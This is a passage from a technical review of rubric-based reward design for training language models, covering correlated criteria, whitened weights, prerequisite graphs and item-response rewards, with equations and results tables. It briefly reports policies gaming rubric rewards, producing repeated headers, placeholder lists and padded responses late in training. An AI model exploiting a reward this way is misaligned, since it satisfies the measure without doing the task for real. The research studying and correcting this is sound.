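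Clipping extreme scores worked better, raising the two shares to 77.2% and 42.1%. The method finds a typical low and a typical high score in each group of responses and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. Training Mistral-7B with GRPO raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2 with clipped scores, but only to 45.8 with raw scores.

Unequal gains distort a criterion's influence through the size and spread of its scores, and the study didn't measure correlations between criteria. Its standard for a correct ranking also includes any double counting, because it ranks responses by the number of criteria they meet. By that standard, rollout A in the medicine example is better than B, and a method that counted readability once would rank the pair incorrectly.

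### An experiment that measured verdict correlations

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that overlapping criteria do harm in training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress on other benchmarks. On science questions, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model peaked near step 200 and was 21.5 points lower at step 600. Late in training, the model's responses consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

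Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. This works less well when criteria overlap. If each criterion is dropped with probability 0.5, all four readability criteria are absent together in only 6% of steps. In the other steps, at least one of them still rewards the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping criteria with similar text as a block, which removes all four half the time.

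To measure how much of a dropped criterion's signal survived, they found its highest verdict correlation with any criterion still in use. Among criteria whose verdicts varied within a group, this correlation averaged 41% when criteria were dropped independently and 7% when they were dropped in blocks built from the verdict correlations themselves. Training used blocks built from the text instead, so 7% is a best case. Even so, models trained with block dropout scored higher with the stronger judge than those trained with independent dropout, in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

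This is good evidence that correlated criteria can preserve a bad incentive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of local dependence, because the correlations don't control for quality. There was also only one training run per condition. Blocks removed more of the reward's variance, about 30% instead of 20%, although Yang and colleagues report that this alone doesn't explain the gains.

Dropout also does not restore the intended balance between criteria. Before standardisation, independent dropout multiplies every rollout's average advantage by the same factor, so rollout A would keep its lead over B on average. Changing that requires merging or reweighting the criteria, or using a method such as whitening or a graph of prerequisites, which the next section covers.

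### Repetition as emphasis

A rubric's author might object that there is nothing to correct. If the rubric has four items on readability because readability matters most, then A is the better answer and the points reward ranks it correctly.

The objection is right if a weight states how much a criterion matters. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which one criterion can make up for another. With equal points, avoiding jargon is worth as much as giving the correct dose, however correlated the verdicts are. An author who accepts that rate has no reason to change the reward just because the four verdicts usually agree, even if readability accounts for 87% of the variance.

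A weight can also reflect how much a verdict reveals about quality. Yazdani and colleagues derive the weights that are best in this sense, which give the sum the highest signal-to-noise ratio for small differences in quality. Under local independence, each weight is proportional to the slope of the criterion's pass rate, $P_j'(z)$, divided by the variance of its verdict. Because the slope and the variance both change with quality, no fixed set of weights is best at every quality level when the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

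Local dependence changes these weights. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts at fixed quality and $P'$ is the list of slopes, the best weights for a sum are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}P'$$

This reduces to the previous rule when the verdicts are independent. If the four readability criteria have equal slopes and variances and a correlation of 0.5 at fixed quality, each gets 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.4 of the weight of a comparable independent criterion. The 0.4 points in the GRPO example come from this calculation.

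The two kinds of weight can differ greatly for the same criterion. Correct spelling may be a good sign of a careful answer without mattering much to the patient. Training on evidence weights would then reward the policy for correct spelling, and the policy could improve its spelling without making its answers more careful.

*RAR^2* (2026) also keeps importance separate from evidence by giving each criterion both an importance weight and a reliability score. It bases the reliability score on how far the verdicts reflect stable differences between responses rather than noise in the judging. This score can identify criteria that the judge applies inconsistently, but it can't identify duplicates, because a copy is as reliable as the original.

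Rubric writers can label a criterion as important instead of repeating it. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to reserve "essential" for facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the response, and "optional" for extras such as style. But these labels apply to single criteria, so splitting a requirement still raises its total weight. Suppose the dose and the interaction are essential, with a weight of 1.0 each, and readability is important, with a weight of 0.7. If readability is a single criterion, A gets a reward of 0.7 / 2.7 = 0.26. If it is split into four criteria of 0.7 each, A gets 2.8 / 4.8 = 0.58, which puts it ahead of B.

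A reward can keep the two decisions apart by first averaging the verdicts within each group and then applying the author's weights to the groups:

$$R = v_{\text{read}}\,\frac{G_1+G_2+G_3+G_4}{4} + v_{\text{dose}}\,G_5 + v_{\text{int}}\,G_6$$

An author who wants readability to make up two thirds of the reward can set $v_{\text{read}}$ to 2/3 and each of the other two weights to 1/6, which reproduces the original points reward. An author who considers the three equally important can set each weight to 1/3, and B then scores higher than A. With equal weights, the readability verdicts account for 30% of the variance instead of 87%, even if they correlate at 0.8. Asking about readability four times still helps average out the judge's inconsistency, but it no longer changes readability's weight in the reward.

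## Pruning, reweighting and linking criteria

Averaging the verdicts within a group requires someone to decide which criteria belong together. Several methods from 2026 automate the correction without fitting a model of latent quality. They use the text of the criteria, the correlations between verdicts, or a graph of which criteria presuppose others.

### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address two faults in rubrics written by language models. Many criteria are so broad that nearly every response meets them, and many overlap. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with eight sample answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reads them and drafts a rubric. Whenever more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model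 writes two narrower criteria that might distinguish between those answers.

Each new criterion must then pass several filters. One discards criteria that favour an answer from the much weaker Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. Another uses a language model to check whether an existing criterion already covers at least 70% of the new one's meaning, and a third checks for contradictions. The loop stops once the filters reject a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

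The redundancy filter compares meanings, so it would probably catch the overlap between "uses plain language" and "avoids jargon", which share no words. But it misses some obvious overlaps. Shen and colleagues print a rubric for a sales email that offers website speed optimization to online shops and should be as short as possible. The loop expanded this rubric from seven criteria to 30. Criterion 22 nearly repeats criterion 21, which requires the email to explain that a faster site can improve search rankings and therefore revenue. The draft rubric's 100-word limit became a vaguer criterion about concise language, while most of the new criteria reward the email for including more content.

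The filter also isn't meant to remove the dependence that splitting itself creates between parts with different meanings.

*Many Voices, One Reward* avoids such filters partly because a language model that merges criteria may introduce its own biases. Pruning by correlation is no safer, because it can discard useful information. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria correlated at about 0.60 on average over 210 attempts. The scores appear to reflect two or three underlying factors, but each criterion still added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work.

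### The error bound and whitened weights

Shen and colleagues justify their method with a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong one of two responses. Let $Y$ be +1 or −1 according to which response is really better, and let $\hat Y_k$ be criterion $k$'s vote. The *edge* $\mu_k$ measures how well the vote tracks the truth. A criterion that votes correctly 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8, and one that guesses has an edge of 0. The noise is what remains, $Z_k = \hat Y_k - \mu_k Y$, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. With weights $w$, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

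$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

Adding criteria with a positive edge increases the numerator, and correlation among their errors increases the denominator. If the noise correlates at 0.3, the earlier formula for correlated errors makes 7 equally good criteria equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 equivalent to only 3.0.

The weights that minimise the bound are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the same form as the best evidence weights in the previous section. But computing them requires the edges, and estimating those takes labelled comparisons. Shen and colleagues avoid this by transforming the votes so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance, a step called *whitening*, and giving every transformed vote the same weight. In terms of the original criteria, the weights are

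$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. They prove that this choice is the safest when nothing is known about which transformed votes carry the signal, except that none points the wrong way.

### How much the weights contribute

Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses to difficult questions, and on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which a GPT-4o judge chose the better response.

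| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Refined, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

With a naive rubric, the judge scored below chance on JudgeBench. The best version scored 30.4 points higher, but whitening added only 3.3 of those points. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric added 23.9, and splitting and filtering added 3.2. The best version beat a judge with no rubric by 17.7 points, and whitening contributed less than a fifth of that gain.

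On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, the 3.3-point gain amounts to about 12 pairs, and the lead over weights chosen by a language model is about three pairs. The 2.5-point gain on PPE is better evidence because that set is much larger. The source of the sample answers affected accuracy far more than the weights did. When a mixture of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the sample answers, accuracy with whitened weights on JudgeBench fell from 73.3 to 60.3.

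One comparison suggests that whitening counteracts redundancy. When Shen and colleagues let the loop run until it had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0 to 66.3, while accuracy with whitened weights barely changed, at 73.1.

They also trained two policies on 4,000 prompts from real users, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. During training, the reward of Qwen3-4B rose by up to 160% with the new method and by 10 to 20% with older kinds of rubric. Those percentages aren't comparable, since each reward comes from a different rubric. A method that splits every criterion most answers meet probably starts with a low reward and has more room to rise. Scores on separate benchmarks are more informative:

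| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | Refined, equal weights | Refined, whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 77.9 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 55.9 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | 67.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 37.1 | 47.6 | 49.3 |

Whitening added 1.5 to 2.5 points in each case. Equal weights alone produced most of the improvement, except for Llama on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills.

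*Not All Criteria Matter* provides an independent test that changes only the weights and keeps the rubrics and verdicts fixed. Whitening had a small but fairly consistent benefit. It beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points (1.7 on average), and in 13 of 15 training comparisons across three policies.

The study's own method did better still, with an average gain of 2.6 points over equal weights. A language model judges which criterion in each pair matters more, and the weights are derived from these judgments. The method doesn't discount duplicates, because two copies of an important criterion would both receive a high weight. The result therefore suggests that unequal importance matters at least as much as redundancy on these benchmarks. However, the size of the lead is uncertain because the researchers chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark.

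### What whitening does to near-duplicates

If two criteria's votes correlate at $\rho$, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all have variance 1, whitening gives each of the correlated pair a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and the third a weight of 1. If all three also have the same edge and the correlation is entirely noise, the best weight for each of the pair is $1/(1+\rho)$, with the third still at 1.

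| Correlation | Whitened weight of each | Whitened weight of the pair | Best weight of each | Best weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 1.63 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.745 | 1.49 | 0.556 | 1.11 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.707 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even when two criteria are near-copies, the pair counts 1.41 times as much as a single criterion. In general, $m$ near-copies count $\sqrt{m}$ times as much, so four count twice as much and nine count three times as much.

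Whitening assumes that every transformed vote is equally informative, but the transformed votes of two near-copies each carry less signal than an independent vote. The best weights therefore apply the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ twice, while whitened weights apply it only once.

In the medicine rubric, the four readability criteria correlate at 0.5 when quality is held fixed. Whitening that noise gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2.5} = 0.63$, compared with 0.4 under the best weights. Rollout A, which meets only those four criteria, scores 2.53, and rollout B, which meets only the two accuracy criteria, scores 2. Whitening narrows the gap but still scores the clear answer that omits the dose above the accurate one that is hard to read.

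If a block of criteria is uncorrelated with the rest of the rubric, whitening makes its share of the reward's variance equal to its share of the criteria. In the earlier example with four criteria that correlate at 0.8 and two independent ones, the block's share falls from 87% to 67%, or four sixths. Whitening therefore removes the extra influence that comes from correlation, but not the influence that comes from having four criteria on one subject. That may suit an author who repeats a requirement for emphasis.

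Whitening also helps when criteria conflict. In the earlier example, where one criterion rewards brevity and four reward more content, whitening gives brevity about twice the weight of each of the others, which is enough to make brief rollouts score slightly higher than long ones.

### Signal in the covariance

The bound concerns the covariance of the noise, the variation that remains once the correct label is known. Noise can't be separated from signal without labels. In their appendix, Shen and colleagues estimate the covariance of the scores, which contain both. Two criteria that both track quality well will correlate for that reason alone, and whitening will give them less weight as a result.

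An example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose two criteria favor the better response 90% of the time and a third does so 60% of the time, with independent errors, so none of them is redundant. The last column gives the ratio $(w^\top\mu)^2/(w^\top\Sigma w)$, computed with the true noise covariance; higher is better.

| Weights | Each accurate criterion | Weak criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
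| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1.93 |
| Whitened with the noise covariance | 1 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| Whitened with the covariance of the votes | 1 | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| Best | 1 | 0.09 | 3.60 |

Whitening without labels gives the least useful criterion the most weight and does worse than no correction, because it treats correlation that reflects quality as redundancy.

This wouldn't happen with the best weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. When the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, the covariance of the votes is $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, and using it in place of $\Sigma$ only multiplies the weights by a constant. But computing them still requires knowing the edges.

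The problem disappears if all criteria have the same edge and noise variance, because shared signal then adds the same amount to every correlation. It is mild in the medicine rubric, where whitening the raw correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 gives a readability criterion 0.68 of the weight of an accuracy criterion, instead of 0.63. The risk is greatest when some criteria are much more informative than others. In the rubrics that Yazdani and colleagues tested, fitted quality explained most of the association between verdicts. If fitted quality mostly reflects real quality, most of what whitening removes is signal. Whitening still helps in practice, which suggests that informativeness doesn't vary too much within typical rubrics, or that the remaining noise is correlated strongly enough to make up for the loss.

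The covariance is also hard to estimate. Shen and colleagues show that, when the estimate is close enough, the error in $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^{-3/2}$ times the error in the covariance, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For two criteria with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, $\lambda$ is $1-\rho$. The factor is 5.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 177 at 0.98, so the guarantee is weakest for near-duplicates. A covariance matrix has no inverse if it covers 20 criteria but is computed from eight responses, or if it includes a criterion that every response meets. Estimating the covariance takes many more responses or added regularisation.

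Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use a simpler formula that needs no matrix inverse. Their judge compares every pair among eight rollouts on each criterion and records the win rates. The weight of criterion $k$ is proportional to the spread of its win rates times $\sum_{\ell\neq k}(1-\rho_{k\ell})$, where $\rho_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with criterion $\ell$. They then blend this weight with one for importance.

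The formula works better for short rubrics than for long ones. If two criteria are exact copies and all others are uncorrelated with equal spread, each copy gets $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of the weight of another criterion. With three criteria, the pair together has the weight of one other criterion, as it should. With five it has 1.5 times that weight, and with twelve, 1.8 times. The rubrics in *MatrixReward* have three to five criteria. Qwen3-8B trained with the formula averaged 63.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for the importance weights alone and 61.5 for a variant that ignored correlations. The variant also measured spread differently, so the gap between it and the full formula isn't purely the effect of accounting for redundancy. With only eight rollouts, unrelated criteria can easily correlate at 0.5 by chance.

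Weights that depend on the current rollouts can also make results worse. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most, and it scored below ordinary training.

### Criteria that presuppose others

Neither a filter nor fixed weights can make one criterion a prerequisite for another. Suppose a rubric includes "gives the correct maximum dose" and "explains why that maximum matters", and a response states the wrong dose but explains well why nobody should exceed it. The judge may reasonably mark the second criterion as met, and a weighted sum then gives credit for it.

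Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this *false credit propagation*: a criterion adds a reward or a penalty although the condition that would justify it is absent. Their correction, GEAR, represents each rubric as a graph in which arrows run from a condition (the parent) to the criterion that depends on it (the child). An arrow has one of three types, each with a *retention factor* $\lambda$, the fraction of the child's score that survives when the parent fails:

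- a weak prerequisite, where the child still has some value alone ($\lambda = 0.6$)
- a strong prerequisite, where it has little ($\lambda = 0.2$)
- an activation, where the child doesn't apply at all unless the parent holds ($\lambda = 0$)

The judge gives each criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met. GEAR then works through the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted probability

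$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of $i$. A criterion without parents keeps its original probability. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the rubric's positive points.

In the example, suppose the dose is a strong prerequisite for the explanation, and the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.9. The table compares GEAR with *hard gating*, which removes all of the child's credit when the parent fails. Here, the parent fails if its probability is below 0.5.

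| Probability that the dose is correct | Explanation, weighted sum | Explanation, GEAR | Explanation, hard gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

If the two criteria carry equal points and the dose is almost certainly wrong, the reward is 0.50 under the weighted sum and 0.18 under GEAR. Between 0.4 and 0.6, where the judge is unsure, GEAR changes the score gradually, while hard gating jumps from no credit to full credit.

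### Soft and hard gates in training

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only how they combined the verdicts. They scored the results with a judge not used in training and averaged the scores over three runs per method.

| Policy and benchmark | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
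| Qwen2.5-7B, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

GEAR scored 5.5 to 8.4 points higher than the weighted sum, far more than the variation between runs. Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum every time, even though it used the same graph as GEAR. GEAR's gains also appeared under the benchmarks' own scoring methods, and human annotators preferred the GEAR policy's response in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A graph with randomly rearranged arrows scored slightly below the weighted sum, so suppressing some criteria doesn't alone explain the benefit.

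More than half of GEAR's gain is available without a graph at reward time. Lv and colleagues rewrote each child criterion to state the condition, then used an ordinary weighted sum. The average over both policies and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A rubric author can get much of the benefit by writing "gives the correct maximum dose and explains why it matters", but that criterion tests two things.

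They also measured *leakage*, the average share of a rubric's points that a child still contributes when the judge accepts it but rejects its parent. GEAR cut leakage by 96.5%, from 0.0922 to 0.0032. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because leakage is calculated from the same graph and judge scores that GEAR uses. Hard gating reduces leakage to zero by construction and still trains worse policies. On 300 cases that people had labelled independently, GEAR cut leakage by 88%, from 0.082 to 0.010.

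Suppression also has the drawback of lowering children's scores even when the judge accepted both parent and child. In these cases, GEAR kept only 27% of the child's score on average, and hard gating kept 19%. If an accepted child has only one parent, and that parent was accepted and has no parents of its own, GEAR can't reduce the child's score by more than half. Many of these children must therefore have had another parent or a grandparent that failed. On the human-labelled cases, GEAR did better, keeping 65% while hard gating kept 23%.

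Hard gates may work when the verdicts are reliable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a vision-language model with a reward that drops to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A program checks many of the criteria against known answers, and their judge was right on 95% of individual criteria. But it got every criterion right for only 87% of responses, and one wrong verdict on an essential criterion can erase the reward. Their model beat one trained only on checks of the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method changed much else besides the gate, so this gain isn't evidence for gating itself.

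### Who checks the graph

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, built the graphs from the prompt and the rubric. It assigned each criterion a role, such as core requirement or penalty, then labelled the pairs of criteria that those roles allowed. It was also the judge during training. HealthBench rubrics had 11.5 criteria and 10.9 arrows on average, so checking every arrow by hand would be nearly as much work as writing the rubrics.

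Two annotators checked a sample of 180 arrows, 60 from each benchmark. They accepted 91.7% as real dependencies, and 87.3% of those had the right type, so about 80% were fully correct. If that rate holds for HealthBench, a typical HealthBench rubric has about two arrows that are false or have the wrong type. The audit didn't look for missing arrows. Because an arrow can only reduce a child's contribution, a false one makes a response lose credit for something it did well, and a missing one leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

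Arrows into penalties carry a more serious risk. The instructions for labelling HealthBench rubrics include a model example in which "mentions the patient is pregnant" activates the penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The penalty should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which is the same for every rollout, but the arrow makes it depend on whether the response mentions the pregnancy. If a response recommends the drug and never mentions the pregnancy, the parent fails, the retention factor is zero, and the penalty disappears. Suppose the penalty is 8 points, and the judge assigns a 95% probability that the response recommends the drug and a 5% probability that it mentions the pregnancy. GEAR then deducts about 0.4 points instead of 7.6. The annotators' audit would catch such an arrow only if they considered what happens when the parent fails.

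An author who uses GEAR should therefore check every activation arrow that leads to a penalty, which means checking far fewer arrows than the full graph contains.

### What each correction needs and misses

| Correction | What it needs | What it corrects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy filter | Text of the criteria | Paraphrases | Shared traits, prerequisites, halo |
| Whitened weights | Many unlabelled verdicts on the same rubric | Part of the extra influence of correlated criteria | The difference between overlap and shared signal; halo |
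| GEAR | A checked graph and a probability for each criterion | Credit or penalties without their condition | Duplicates, shared traits, competing criteria, halo |
| Gate on essential criteria | Labels for essential criteria and a reliable judge | Compensation for an essential failure | Overlap among the criteria behind the gate |

Block dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested, also relies on text and misses the same cases as a redundancy filter. GEAR doesn't correct for duplicates, because a criterion isn't a condition for its paraphrase. Even if GEAR's graph linked the two, a response that met both would still earn both sets of points.

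None of these methods corrects a halo effect that spans every criterion. If the judge's general impression raises all the correlations equally, the whitened weights stay equal and the reward ranks the rollouts as before. Reading the rubric doesn't reveal the problem either.

Whitening also discounts the correlations that GEAR strengthens. When a response gives the wrong dose, GEAR takes away credit for the explanation too, so the two scores become more strongly correlated. Whitening would treat that correlation as redundancy and reduce the weight of both. Anyone who combines the methods should estimate the whitened weights from the original verdicts and leave linked criteria out of the discount. Otherwise, the weights will partly cancel the penalty that GEAR adds.

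## Whether item response models improve reward estimates

Whitening and GEAR change how much each verdict counts, but the reward is still a weighted sum. With an item response model, the reward can instead be the level of quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts on a response. Yazdani and colleagues train policies on that estimate and call their method Rubric Response Theory (RRT). RRT assumes local independence, so any gain it brings does not come from correcting for dependence.

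### How the method computes a reward

RRT needs a difficulty and a discrimination for every criterion, but one group of rollouts is too small to estimate them reliably. A small neural network therefore predicts them from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Yazdani and colleagues first fit this network to stored verdicts, and training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt, and the judge gives a verdict on each criterion in a separate call.
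2. The network predicts the parameters, and a numerical search finds the most probable quality of each rollout.
3. GRPO takes these qualities as rewards and updates the policy.
4. The network takes one small learning step that makes the new verdicts more probable, with the estimated qualities held fixed.

Step 2 starts from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is then

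$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\,\sum_j \log P(G_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2}\right]$$

The last term keeps the estimate finite when a rollout meets every criterion or none.

Step 4 is there because criteria become easier as the policy improves. The updates raised the correlation between predicted pass rates and actual pass rates at the next training step only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.60. They took about 0.1% as long as a training step.

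### Why the normal curve separates tied rollouts

RRT gives the probability of meeting a criterion as $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. It treats ties differently from the logistic curve. Suppose every discrimination is 1. Under the logistic model, the most probable quality satisfies

$$\sum_j G_j = \sum_j P_j(z) + z$$

The verdicts appear only on the left, as a count. Two rollouts that meet the same number of criteria therefore get the same reward, whichever criteria they meet. Under the normal curve the condition is

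$$\sum_j s_j(z)\,\bigl(G_j - P_j(z)\bigr) = z, \qquad s_j(z) = \frac{\phi(z-b_j)}{P_j(z)\,(1-P_j(z))}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The factor $s_j$ is 1.6 when quality equals the criterion's difficulty and 2.4 when the two are two units apart. Verdicts on very hard or very easy criteria therefore get more weight, and it matters which criteria a rollout meets.

The table shows this calculation for a rubric with two criteria, "uses plain language" and "names the main interaction". Each rollout meets one of them.

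| Difficulty of plain language, interaction | Criterion met | Logistic reward | Normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Plain language | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0 and 2 | Interaction | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| −2 and 0 | Plain language | −0.28 | −0.43 |
| −2 and 0 | Interaction | −0.28 | −0.62 |

The interaction is two units harder than plain language in both halves, but the order of the two rollouts reverses. In the upper half, the interaction is so hard that meeting it is strong evidence of quality, whereas in the lower half, plain language is so easy that failing it is strong evidence against quality. With the normal curve, then, the rollout that meets the harder criterion doesn't always rank higher, and the order of two rollouts can change as the network revises its difficulty estimates.

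On real verdicts with all discriminations set to 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of the pairs with equal counts on the Medical dataset and 39.3% on Science, while the logistic curve separated none. Most of the pairs that the normal curve did not separate probably had identical verdicts on every criterion, and no curve can separate such pairs.

Ties are not very common to begin with, though. In groups of eight rollouts, the points reward tied 5.8% of pairs on Medical and 20.6% on Science, and RRT reduced these shares to 3.6% and 19.1%. Relying on surprising verdicts is also risky, because they may be mistakes by the judge. One verdict can contribute at most $a_j$ to the slope of the log-likelihood under the logistic curve, but there is no limit under the normal curve.

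### Predicting one verdict from the others

A good estimate of quality should help predict verdicts that weren't used to make it. Yazdani and colleagues removed one verdict at a time, estimated quality from the rest, and predicted the missing one. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a met criterion receives a higher predicted probability than an unmet one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over four datasets and two policies.

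| Prediction based on | All criteria pooled | Within each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other verdicts | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Text of the criterion only | 74.1 | 50.0 |
| RRT, all discriminations equal | 79.4 | 65.8 |
| RRT | 79.5 | 65.8 |

When results are pooled over all criteria, RRT does about ten points better than the plain average of a rollout's other verdicts because it accounts for how hard each criterion is. But GRPO compares rollouts graded on the same criteria, so the last column is more relevant to training. In that column, RRT is no better than the plain average at predicting which rollouts meet a criterion.

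Estimating discrimination adds only 0.1 points to the pooled figure and lowers the RubricBench figure by 0.6. In a test that kept the predicted verdict in the estimate, the gain was 0.7 points. Discrimination is the only parameter through which RRT can give less weight to a whole criterion regardless of its difficulty, so with such a small gain, RRT can do little to correct for bad criteria. Estimating discrimination helped somewhat more when the researchers corrupted the verdicts, making the order of rollouts more stable in every condition they tested.

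The choice of curve also made little difference to prediction. In the test that included the verdict, the normal curve scored 87.1%, the logistic curve 86.3%, and an asymmetric curve 87.2%.

### Training results

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training with RRT scored higher than training with any other reward in the comparison. The score is the share of available points earned on held-out prompts, averaged over the four datasets.

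| Training reward | Share of points |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 70.0 |
| Points reward | 73.8 |
| DIVA (weights by variance) | 73.1 |
| POW3R (weights by contrast) | 74.7 |
| RRT, difficulty from the current rollouts' pass rates | 73.9 |
| RRT, difficulty from stored pass rates | 73.8 |
| RRT, network fixed during training | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated during training | 75.5 |

RRT led the points reward by 1.7 points, whether or not every criterion counted equally. The advantage disappeared with other policies. RRT met 0.2 points fewer criteria than the points reward with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points more with Llama-3.1-8B.

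Each of these results comes from one training run, and the published confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts. In a related study, RAR², Yin, Huang and colleagues trained each policy three times with an ordinary rubric reward, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points across runs. If RRT scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 between runs on each dataset, the difference between two four-dataset averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The gain of 1.7 would then be hard to explain by chance, while the other two differences would be indistinguishable from zero.

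It is unclear why only one of the three policies benefited. Qwen3.5-4B was the strongest and the only one that reasoned before answering. More of its criteria also had the same verdict on every rollout, so fewer criteria could distinguish between rollouts.

The two rows with pass rates are the most informative control. They use the same curve and the same search for the most probable quality, but take difficulty from observed pass rates and set every discrimination to 1. They did no better than the points reward, so replacing the sum with an item response model wasn't enough, and the gain depended on the parameters that the network predicted. The comparison changes both difficulty and discrimination, so we can't tell which mattered. A run with predicted difficulties and equal discriminations would have separated their effects.

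The gains were larger on difficult criteria. Yazdani and colleagues sorted the criteria in each of the Medical and Science sets into four bands by how often the untrained Qwen3.5-4B met them. RRT beat the points reward by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including every band where the untrained model met at most three quarters of the criteria. This is as expected from a reward that gives extra credit for meeting hard criteria.

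RRT also produced shorter responses in all twelve combinations of dataset and policy. On Qwen3.5-2B, training on the points reward increased the median response length by 134%, while RRT increased it by 22% and reached nearly the same score. This may be more useful than the score results, given how often rubric training produces padding, but the study doesn't identify the cause of the difference in length.

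Both outcome measures add up the verdicts on the full rubric, so four paraphrases of one requirement count four times in the evaluation as well as in the reward. A reward that avoided this overcounting could therefore lead to better responses that score lower on these measures.

### Judging half of the criteria

RRT also uses Fisher information to skip some of the judging. At each step, it computes from the current quality estimates how much information each unjudged criterion would give, summed over all rollouts in the group. It sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, re-estimates the qualities and repeats until the budget runs out.

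The table gives the share of points for Qwen3.5-4B, with the network fixed during training.

| Share of criteria judged | RRT, chosen by information | RRT, chosen at random | Points reward, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.2 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| 95% | 75.1 | – | – |
| 80% | 74.9 | – | – |
| 50% | 73.9 | 73.2 | 71.4 |

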